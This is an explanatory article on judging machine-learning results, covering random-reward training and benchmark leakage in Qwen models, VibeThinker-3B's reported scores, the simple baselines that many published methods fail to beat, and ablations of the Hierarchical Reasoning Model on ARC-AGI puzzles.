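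A coin flip contains no information, so it is odd that training on it does anything. In this kind of training the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the training program makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. With random rewards these adjustments should cancel out. They don't quite do so because of clipping, a rule that restrains how far each update moves a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Wu and colleagues work out that under random rewards, clipping leaves a net push back towards the old value whenever a token drifts past either limit:

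- A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Updates rarely carry it past either one, so on average it stays where it is.
- A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. The downward push never comes, and the upward push remains.

Training on noise therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* describes the same basic mechanism, but the two teams disagree about what it strengthens. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to work through problems in Python code that it never runs. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training, the share with code rose to over 90%. This increase can't explain the whole improvement. If the model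 had used code every time with the same success rate, its score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%, about half the gain from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues think the training mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers. They repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and led to little or no lasting gain. They say this rules out the alternative explanation that Qwen is simply good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy training. That conclusion is too strong, because long sums with messy decimals are a different task from contest problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

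Later work makes the leakage explanation look incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Because the prompts contained no questions, these gains are hard to explain as practice in recalling leaked solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. It is well established that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen2.5, but not how much of the coin-flip gains the leak explains.

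A team that tries a new training method on Qwen2.5-Math and reports a 20-point gain on MATH-500 has only matched the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, one of which trains on a single example, and found large gains on Qwen models but often none on other families. Some gains may also come partly from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply reduced the base models' scores, so much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardized ones. A convincing paper would include a random-reward run, a model from another family, and questions newer than both models.

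### VibeThinker-3B

In June 2026 the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo announced a much bolder claim for a model from the Qwen2.5 family. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. Sina Weibo built the model's predecessor, described in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), from the smallest Qwen2.5-Math model, but built this one from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model that Wu and colleagues did not include in their main tests.

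Weibo also reported a score of 97.1 with extra computation. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five key claims from each and judges whether they are true. The program weights each solution by the share of claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one failed claim gets a weight of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The answer with the most total weight wins. This is a reasonable way to run a small, cheap model, but the 97.1 reflects the whole procedure, not the model alone. The 94.3, which averages 64 single attempts per problem, is the figure to compare with other models.

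A tie with DeepSeek on the 2026 AIME is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, because the test has only 30 questions and leading models score close to the maximum. The nine leading models for which Weibo lists a score all fall between 89.8 and 95.8, a range of less than two questions, and harder tests separate them better.

| Test | Kind of task | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2, 671B | Gemini 3 Pro |
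|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Contest mathematics | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad-level mathematics | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming puzzles | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | Harder programming puzzles | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| IFBench | Following explicit instructions | 74.5 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 70.4 |
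| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

Weibo reported all of VibeThinker's scores itself. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, the machine learning writer Raschka cautions that the rivals' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, and that nobody ran all the models in the same setup.

Good evidence suggests that VibeThinker's mathematical skill is real. Qwen2.5's training data predate the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, so the model could only have seen those questions during Weibo's later training, and Weibo filtered that data for overlapping text. VibeThinker also did no worse on the newer contest, scoring 91.4 in 2025 and 94.3 in 2026. That 2.9-point rise is not unusual, since the ten other small models in Weibo's comparison gained 1.8 points on average. On the 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker leads Qwen3.5-4B by almost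 28 points, far more than chance or a few leaked problems could produce.

The best evidence comes from programming contests held on the website LeetCode between April 25 and May 31, 2026. VibeThinker made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and its programs passed all the hidden tests in 123 of 128 first submissions, or 96.1%. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* (2026) reported that Weibo had finished training the model by then, in which case the problems could not have leaked into its training data. The article wrongly gives the number of problems as 128. Four of the five failures came in a single contest, where seven of the 13 other models also scored exactly 12 out of 16, so most of the models probably failed on the same hard problem.

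The ranking from those contests is less reliable than the pass rate. Weibo appears to have taken the other models' results from LeetCode's public leaderboard, and some look odd. GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, beats VibeThinker by 5 points on LiveCodeBench but trails it by almost 20 on LeetCode. A difference in settings, such as how long each model could reason before answering, seems a likelier cause than a real drop in GLM-5's programming ability.

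One reason to suspect that Weibo tuned its model to the tests is how it made the training data. The company took problems from existing collections, had a program rewrite and expand them, and trained on solutions from what it calls "strong teacher models". A word filter can miss rewritten problems that closely match test questions, as well as answers the teacher models learned from the tests. The 2026 AIME took place in February, so its questions had been public for about four months when Weibo published its results. None of this shows that any question leaked, but the filter can't rule it out.

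The pattern of scores points more towards narrow tuning. VibeThinker beats Gemini 3 Pro on IFBench, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints. Weibo's last stage of training rewarded the model for obeying rules about format, order, number of items and keywords, which a program could check. This training is useful, but few people would conclude from this score that VibeThinker is better than Gemini 3 Pro at doing what users ask in general. The model is also unsuited to some common work. Raschka points out that Weibo did not train it to use software tools or to work as a programming agent. Weibo recommends it for mathematics, coding and science problems whose answers can be checked.

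Xu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the weak science score and explain it by suggesting that reasoning relies on a few reusable procedures that fit into a small network, while knowledge needs many parameters because there are so many separate facts to store. Namazu Small's poor results on factual questions fit this theory. But Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker, scores 6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. Part of that gap may be luck, since the test has only 198 questions, but the small difference in size can't explain much of it. VibeThinker's base model was built for programming and may have started out with less scientific knowledge.

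The theory also doesn't explain the programming results. VibeThinker trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench but by almost 10 on the harder OJBench, and its gap with Gemini 3 Pro grows from 7 points to 20. Both tests measure reasoning with checkable answers, where a small model is supposed to keep up. The simplest reading is that VibeThinker is extremely good for its size at contest problems, but its remaining gap with the best large models is hard to see on easier tests.

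It isn't possible to tell whether the improvement comes mostly from Weibo's reinforcement learning method or mostly from imitating larger models. Raschka notes that Weibo did not publish controlled ablations for every training stage. Ablations are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed.

### How outsiders can test for leakage

Truncated prompts are the easiest check to run, because they need no new questions and no help from the developer. But the last few words of a mathematics problem are often easy to guess, so the test needs a control. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each problem instead of 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME word for word and Llama completed 3, although neither model could have seen them. The test also detects only close copies. A model trained on paraphrases or on a teacher's solutions may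 fail to reproduce the original wording and still have an unfair advantage. A positive result shows that a model saw the questions, but this doesn't always raise its score, as with the Llemma models.

Rewording the questions, or changing their names and numbers, comes closer to measuring how much a leak helped. A model that relies on memorized answers should do worse on the new versions. Some researchers write the questions as small programs that produce new numbers for every test, so no exact question appears twice. But a small change can make a problem harder, since language models have more trouble with large numbers even when the method stays the same. Zhang, Da and colleagues add that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of all possible problems. A model that memorized one solution can apply it to every variant of the same problem and still fail on a different problem.

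Scores on questions newer than the model are the strongest evidence against leakage, because readers don't have to trust a filter or a promise. Such questions are scarce, though. 新浪科技's promotional article *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (December 4, 2026) reported that a model that runs on a phone, from the Chinese company ModelBest, scored 123 out of 126 on the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, but that contest has only six problems. Writing a larger test takes the kind of effort that went into GSM1k, and its questions stay unseen only until somebody publishes them. Even sending the questions to a company's model over the internet gives that company a copy.

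New contest questions resemble old ones, so a narrowly tuned model will also do well on them, and only a different kind of task will reveal the narrow tuning. VibeThinker is easy to test for leakage because Weibo has released its parameters. A downloaded copy will not change, so anyone can run it on the February 2027 AIME.

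## Which simple baselines should an impressive result have to beat?

VibeThinker did well on programming problems it could not have seen, but even a score like that is hard to interpret without the score of a much simpler method on the same questions. If a one-line rule gets 88% on a task, a model that gets 90% has added little, even if the questions are new and the developer ran the test many times.

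### Seven baselines and what each rules out

| Baseline | What it does | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Returns an empty answer or takes no action | The scoring rule rewards inaction |
| Random choice | Picks among the permitted options by chance | There are so few options that guessing works |
| Commonest answer | Gives the same answer every time | Most cases share one answer |
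| The rule already in use | Applies the checklist, formula or software people rely on now | Somebody had already solved the task |
| Linear model or word-count classifier | Adds up weighted inputs | Simple cues are enough |
| Starting model | Runs the same network without the new training | The ability was already there |
| Larger model, same budget | Spends the same money or computing time on a bigger network | The gain comes from spending more on each question |

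The first three baselines take a few minutes to run and need no training. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A word-count classifier does this with the number of times each word appears in a text, ignoring word order. If it passes a test meant to measure understanding, other systems may be passing by spotting the same words.

The right baselines depend on the claim. A decision model such as Jev should beat the rules a company already uses for the same decisions. A new network design should beat a standard network of the same size trained on the same data, such as a plain transformer for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

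A small model that makes many attempts should be compared with larger models given the same amount of computation. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's active parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter model that writes 32 solutions uses about as much as a 96-billion-parameter model that writes one of the same length. VibeThinker's score of 97.1, which used 32 solutions and extra checking, should therefore be compared with a single attempt by a model of that size, or several attempts by a somewhat smaller one.

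Simple baselines are especially useful for checking claims that a small model matches a large one. Two models can tie because the small one is very good or because the test can't distinguish between them. If a linear model ties with both, the second explanation is probably right.

### A 90% score when 88% of cases share one answer

Suppose an insurer tests a small model on 1,000 claims, of which 880 are honest and 120 fraudulent, and the model is right about 900 of them. Calling every claim honest would be right 880 times. The model's score above baseline is therefore 2 points. To compare tasks with different baselines, divide that by the room there was for improvement:

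share of the possible gain = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline) = (90 − 88) / (100 − 88) = 17%

The model makes 100 mistakes, compared with 120 for always giving the same answer. On another task, where half the answers are yes and half are no, a model that scores 80% has achieved (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%, of the possible gain over always giving the same answer. That is a much better result than the first model's, even though the score is lower.

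Accuracy can still hide what the insurer wants to know, as these invented models show:

| System | Frauds caught, out of 120 | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every claim honest | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 90% |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| Model C | 110 | 120 | 87% |

A baseline is only informative on a measure that the user cares about. Models A and B have the same accuracy, but B catches more than twice as many frauds. Model C is less accurate than a rule that catches no frauds, yet an insurer with enough staff to check 230 flagged claims might prefer it. C finds 110 frauds in those claims, while 230 claims picked at random would include about 28.

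### Tests that reward doing nothing

τ-bench tests how well agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with software tools, handle customer service. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gave the benchmark's airline tasks to a program that returned only empty responses. The program passed 38% of them, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

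Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An empty response leaves the booking unchanged, so the scoring program counts it as a correct refusal. The GPT-4o agent was probably more useful than its score suggests, since it must have completed some requests that required action. Reporting results on those requests separately from results on requests that should be refused would show this.

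Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in their methods of judging success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

An older example comes from a set of simulated bodies that researchers use to test methods for learning to walk. The humanoid body earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 5,000 points. One research team used 2,500 points as its threshold for success.

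### Walking without a neural network

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) pointed out that the humanoid is rewarded for standing still. They were looking for the simplest method that could pass these walking tests, which researchers had mostly been attempting with neural networks and increasingly complicated training.

They replaced the network with a linear controller, a table of weights M that turns sensor readings directly into movements. Training starts with every weight at zero and repeats three steps:

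1. Draw several sets of small random changes to the weights, each called δ.
2. For each δ, run the simulated body once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and record the rewards r₊ and r₋.
3. Shift the weights towards the changes that earned more: M becomes M + c × Σ(r₊ − r₋)δ, where c sets the size of the step.

The researchers also put the sensor readings on a common scale, adjusted c to the spread of the rewards, and in some versions ignored the least promising changes.

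The linear controller did about as well overall as Soft Actor-Critic, one of the strongest deep learning methods of the time. It scored higher on two of the bodies, Hopper (3,306 points to about 3,000) and Walker2d (4,205 to about 3,500), but lower on Ant (2,072 to about 2,500) and much lower on HalfCheetah (5,024 to about 11,500). On the humanoid it averaged over 11,500, the highest reward anyone had reported. It also needed about a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competing method.

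These comparisons have weaknesses. Mania and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from published papers and averaged their own scores over only three random seeds, as was common then. When they ran 100 seeds, their method succeeded about 70% of the time on most bodies but only 20% on Walker2d.

*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) suggests that the good results came from having a smaller space to search. In its example, trying random controller settings meant searching 17 dimensions, compared with 6,000 for trying random actions at every step. A linear controller would presumably do much worse if it had to steer from camera images, but a neural network's success on these bodies was weak evidence that the task needed a neural network.

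### Adding two effects together beats seven gene models

Biologists can turn individual genes up or down and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Several teams have trained large networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such networks and two other deep learning systems in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

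The first test used data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half, repeating this with five random splits. The baseline adds the two genes' separate effects. If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5, rises to 7 when gene A is activated and to 6 when gene B is, the prediction for both together is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. This calculation uses no data on pairs, yet every model had a substantially larger error.

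Simple addition can't predict surprising combinations, where two genes together do more or less than the sum of their effects. No model predicted these combinations better than a baseline that assumed nothing would change. In another test, on single genes missing from the training data, no deep learning model consistently did better than predicting the average of the training results.

One method that did win consistently was a linear model first trained on a separate set of gene-switching experiments. Data from that kind of experiment apparently helped much more than data from millions of ordinary cells.

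Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that they ran the models badly. Their benchmark covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other groups have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple method they developed at Pfizer beat the best deep learning models. *Systema* found that three leading methods performed about as well as plain averages on ten datasets.

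A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that researchers designing newer benchmarks have looked for measures on which the large models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". A developer who searches for such a measure is choosing a benchmark after seeing the results, but some measures fit a biologist's needs better than others.

Testing practice has changed. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the 2023 paper that introduced one of the seven models, compared it on single genes with an older network, a "no change" rule and a method that passes effects along a map of gene connections. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* later adopted the stronger linear baseline. In September 2026, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response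 prediction models* included simple baselines for every task.

### Fluid equations and the stock market

Sometimes the method to beat is one that professionals already use. Engineers calculate how air and water flow with programs that solve equations step by step, and many papers report neural networks that calculate the flow hundreds or thousands of times faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver. In 60 of them (79%), the comparison was unfair to the solver.

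The most common mistake was comparing speeds at different levels of accuracy. Many papers timed a rough neural network against a standard solver set to high precision, but the solver would also run much faster if the user accepted a rougher answer. Other papers used a slow solver when a much better one existed.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solvers beat the networks in seven. One network that had been reported as a thousand times faster was ten times slower than the stronger solver. Another network's thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, which is still worthwhile. The largest claims were the least reliable, since papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

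In finance, the standard baseline is to buy a set of stocks and hold them. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 language models $100,000 each to trade 20 large American stocks in a simulation covering 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Buying and holding the same stocks returned 0.4%. The abstract says most models struggled to beat this, but in the paper's results eight of the 13 earned higher returns, the best being 2.5%.

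Neither description means much, because the leads are small and unstable. Kimi-K2, which the researchers ranked first, returned 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. Every model lost to buying and holding in the falling market the researchers tested, and beat it in the rising one. The simulation also left out trading costs, which favours agents that may trade every day over an investor who trades once.

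The agents have done worse in longer tests. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, examined FinMem and FinAgent, two trading agents, each of which its developers had tested for six months on five or six stocks. FinMem's published return on Tesla was 61.8%. Li and colleagues got 19.9% with one language model and 5.3% with another, both still far better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. But on Netflix, holding the stock returned 43.1%, more than any version of either agent.

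They then extended the test to two decades and chose stocks at random, including companies that later disappeared from the market. Buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. On stocks that had recently been rising, FinAgent earned more than holding, 14.0% against 9.9%, but holding gave a better return for the risk taken. The agents may even have had an unfair advantage, since their language models had probably been trained on text about much of this period. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could describe Apple's 2021 share price trend from memory.

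A model that scores high on a general test still needs to be compared with simple baselines. In a 50-day live trial, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high LMArena scores did not necessarily trade well.

### When the starting score is too low

A training method can look good because its developers underestimated how well the model performed before training. Chandak and colleagues checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found this problem in most of them. For example, the *Spurious Rewards* paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% in standardized tests, and two other papers found about the same. The gain from random rewards is 21.4 points when measured from 49%, but only about 6 points when measured from 64.3%.

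The smaller figure may be unfair too. A reader of the same study's post on the forum LessWrong, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, objected that a better testing setup might have raised the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should retest every model in the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released their trained models. Their main point still holds despite this objection, since if better prompts and settings can produce much of the gain, the training may have taught the model little beyond how to present its answers.

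The score reported after training can also be wrong. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested published models, including some of the small ones that Hochlehnert and colleagues had tested. Open-RS3 scored 30.9 on the 2024 AIME, close to the 29.7 in the earlier retest and far below the 46.7 its developers had reported. The larger DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6, slightly above the reported 50.0. Some of the original figures used a different scoring method, so not all the gaps reflect bad testing. Tu and colleagues still consider this kind of training effective on tasks with checkable answers.

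Randomly changing a model's parameters has also become a serious baseline for reinforcement learning. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a model, made small random changes to each copy's parameters, tested the copies on a few practice problems, and answered each new question by a vote among the best 50. With the same amount of training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

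The comparison favours guessing, because 50 copies vote while most of the rival models answer once. When the rivals also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and the differences between methods shrank as training went on. Keeping only the single best copy worked much less well, but as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains, every copy kept has to answer each question, which adds computation. Guessing also failed on a 100-million-parameter model and helped only a little at 500 million, so it is a useful baseline mainly for models of about 1.5 billion parameters or more.

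The paper also shows how much the starting score matters. On the school arithmetic test GSM8k, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% after random guessing. Problems it had previously failed to solve account for 12.3 points of that, and answers that were already right but in a format the grading program rejected account for another 19.0. This implies a starting score of about 56%. Elsewhere the paper reports that the same model scored 79.8% on the same test before any changes, probably because the grading was less strict. Random guessing therefore added about 31 points or about 7, depending on which starting score is used.

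### Why developers leave baselines out or run them badly

Developers spend months tuning their own system and perhaps an afternoon tuning the baseline. If they try 20 settings for their system and only one for the baseline, their system can come out ahead by luck alone, just as it can when they pick the best of several runs. Careful tuning also produces real improvements that the baseline never gets. Running an old method well can also take expertise. McGreivy and Hakim note that even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation, and many machine learning researchers have no training in the subject.

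A baseline may also be unsuited to the task. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the linear model in one gene paper seemed to be set up to predict no change for any new gene. CPA, another common baseline in that field, was not designed to handle genes missing from its training data.

Incentives make these problems worse. Conferences and journals reward new methods that beat existing ones, and a careful comparison can show that a new method only matches them. McGreivy and Hakim sampled papers on neural networks for physical equations. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. The two researchers also looked at a popular type of network that is known to be slower than standard solvers. Only 8% of a sample of papers on that type mentioned speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the papers that claimed a faster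 method.

Researchers who hope to find uses for a method are less interested in reporting where it fails. Chandak and colleagues also point to the pressure to publish quickly in a fast-moving field. Developers could help by publishing how many settings they tried for each system and inviting someone who uses the older method to run it.

### When a general model can lose and still be worth having

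A specialized method usually needs labelled examples and someone who knows how to build it. A general language model can be used as soon as someone describes the task, and it can do many other tasks too. Suppose a word-count classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples sorts a company's complaints with 90% accuracy, and a general model reaches 84% with no labelled examples. A company that has no labelled complaints, or that changes its categories every month, may reasonably choose the general model.

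This is a good reply, but it doesn't excuse most of the defeats described above. Buying and holding shares requires no training data, and neither does returning an empty response. The gene models had trained on the same experiments as the simple methods that beat them. For fluid equations, the neural network has the data advantage, because it often learns from the output of the standard solver, which needs no training data.

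A comparison should also give the older method credit if it is more general. McGreivy and Hakim advise caution when comparing a specialized neural network with a general-purpose solver, which gives up some speed to handle many kinds of equations.

A developer that relies on this reply can test it by training the simple method on 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled examples and recording when it overtakes the general model. If that takes 50 examples, somebody could label enough in an afternoon, so the general model saves very little work. If it takes 5,000, the saved work may be worth several points of accuracy. The developer could then claim that its model does almost as well as a specialized method without needing any labelled examples. That is a more modest claim than beating the specialized method, but it may be just as valuable to a customer.

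## What happened when a 27-million-parameter model was tested on hidden puzzles?

A fair baseline shows whether a new system improves on older ones, but not which part of the system caused the improvement. Researchers use ablations to find that out. Some especially informative ones were run on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle-solving network that the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025.

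### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

HRM's best-known score comes from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. A puzzle usually has two or three example pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

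*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a later puzzle-solving model, reproduces an easy example. Each input has two small panels separated by a grey column, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels. If the left panel has its top-left and centre cells filled, and the right panel has its centre and bottom-right cells filled, the output marks only the centre. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing this one wouldn't help.

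ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark. Developers can download 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation. The foundation keeps other puzzles off the internet and uses them to check developers' claims.

### What Sapient claimed

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles, which ARC Prize gives as 41%. The model had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles, with no earlier training on text. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%.

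The researchers credited a design inspired by the brain, where different regions work at different speeds. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for the overall plan. The fast module updates twice, then the slow one updates once using the result, and the network repeats this cycle before it produces an answer. An outer loop then feeds the network's internal state back in for further refinement, up to 16 rounds in all.

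To support the comparison with the brain, Wang and colleagues measured how varied each module's activity was while HRM solved Sudoku puzzles. The slow module's activity was 2.98 times as varied as the fast module's, and the corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. They acknowledged that this evidence is only correlational. It also can't show whether two modules solve puzzles better than one.

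In a press release, Sapient Intelligence (2025) quoted its chief executive, Guan Wang, as saying that HRM "actually thinks and reasons like a person". The paper presents the model as an advance "toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". Posts about it on X drew over 4 million views.

The paper's introduction also reports that HRM reached near-perfect accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, but with that many examples it solved 55%. The near-perfect result came from a different experiment, which used 3.8 million examples. The 55% result is still striking because the language models in the comparison solved none of the puzzles, although an ordinary Sudoku program can solve them without any training.

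### The score on hidden puzzles

HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025. The run took just over nine hours and cost $148.50, or $1.48 per puzzle. On 120 hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark released in 2025, HRM scored 2%, which is two or three puzzles. ARC Prize called the 32% score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the 2% score meaningful progress.

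The drop from 41% to 32% is not strong evidence of overfitting. With only 100 hidden puzzles, the score on them has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the 9-point drop is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores. ARC Prize had also never matched the two sets for difficulty. It considered the drop on the high side of normal, and noted that a model overfit to the public puzzles could have fallen to 10% or less.

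The comparison with large models held up less well. Wang and colleagues took the language models' scores from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32%, slightly behind o3-mini-high's 34.5% instead of almost 6 points ahead. The test is small enough that this difference amounts to a tie, which was still a remarkable result for a network of this size.

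### Taking the model apart

Wang and colleagues had published a comparison close to an ablation. They replaced HRM with a plain transformer, the standard design behind language models, and it scored 21.0%, about half of HRM's score. But the transformer apparently lacked both the outer loop and the two modules, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) complained in *Less is More* that it was hard to tell which parts of HRM helped without a table of ablations.

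ARC Prize changed the parts separately, first replacing HRM's two modules with a transformer of the same size and keeping the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level with one round. HRM led with more rounds, but its lead shrank as the number of rounds grew. HRM also did more computation with its 27 million parameters, which may explain part of the lead. Chance may explain some too, because a 5-point gap on 400 puzzles is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent.

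Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached the same conclusion on Sudoku. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model: A Critical Supplementary Material*, they removed the slow module and doubled the depth of the fast one. The simplified network did about as well as the version with both modules.

The outer refinement loop mattered much more. Adding one refinement round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports ARC Prize's results as 19% without refinement and 39% with it. The 19% is close to the 21.0% that Wang and colleagues got from their plain transformer, so the loop, which the transformer lacked, probably accounts for most of the advantage they credited to HRM's design.

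The loop helps mainly during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 rounds and another with a single round, then gave each only one round at test time. The first scored over 15 points higher. Ge and colleagues say their results show the opposite. When they let HRM stop as soon as its built-in signal indicated it had finished, its Sudoku accuracy rose from about 55% to over 90%, because extra rounds could spoil a correct answer. Both findings could be right, since Wang and colleagues had found that the number of rounds at test time matters on Sudoku but makes little difference on ARC-AGI.

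For the third ablation, ARC Prize cut the training data. HRM's training set had 960 puzzles: 400 public training puzzles, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles. Training on those example pairs is legitimate, since every solver receives them and HRM was never given the answers to the test grids. When trained only on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, the model still scored 31%, about three-quarters of its score with the full training set.

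ARC Prize concluded that training mostly stores a separate rule for each evaluation puzzle in the model's parameters. It guessed that a model trained on one puzzle at a time would score about 21%, but didn't have time to test this. CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network that starts from scratch on each puzzle and uses no other data, scores 20% (ARC Prize, 2025), which suggests the guess is reasonable. Its score is half of HRM's public score, with about 1/350 as many parameters.

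The last ablation tested the use of altered copies, which developers make by rotating, flipping and recolouring each puzzle to get more training data. HRM's developers made about 1,000 copies of each puzzle, but ARC Prize found that 300 did nearly as well and 30 came within 4% of the best result. HRM also solves altered copies of each test grid, reverses the alterations, and submits the two most common answers. Using many copies in training helped more than using many to choose the final answers.

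### The puzzle identifier

A person solving an ARC-AGI puzzle looks at the examples, but HRM receives only the new grid and a puzzle identifier when it answers. The identifier is a code for the puzzle and the alteration applied to it. During training, the network learns a list of 512 numbers for each identifier. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a puzzle's examples can influence the answer only through this list.

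A new puzzle has no such list, so the model can't attempt it without more training. ARC Prize's test took hours because HRM had to train on the hidden puzzles' examples before it could answer. The cost of $1.48 per puzzle covers both the training and the answering. A language model can read the examples in its prompt and answer straight away.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested this dependence in a successor to HRM that uses the same identifiers. The model scored 40% with the correct identifiers and zero with blank or random ones. This result confirms how the design works and is not evidence of cheating. A wrong identifier makes the network apply the wrong rule, and a person given another puzzle's examples would fail for the same reason.

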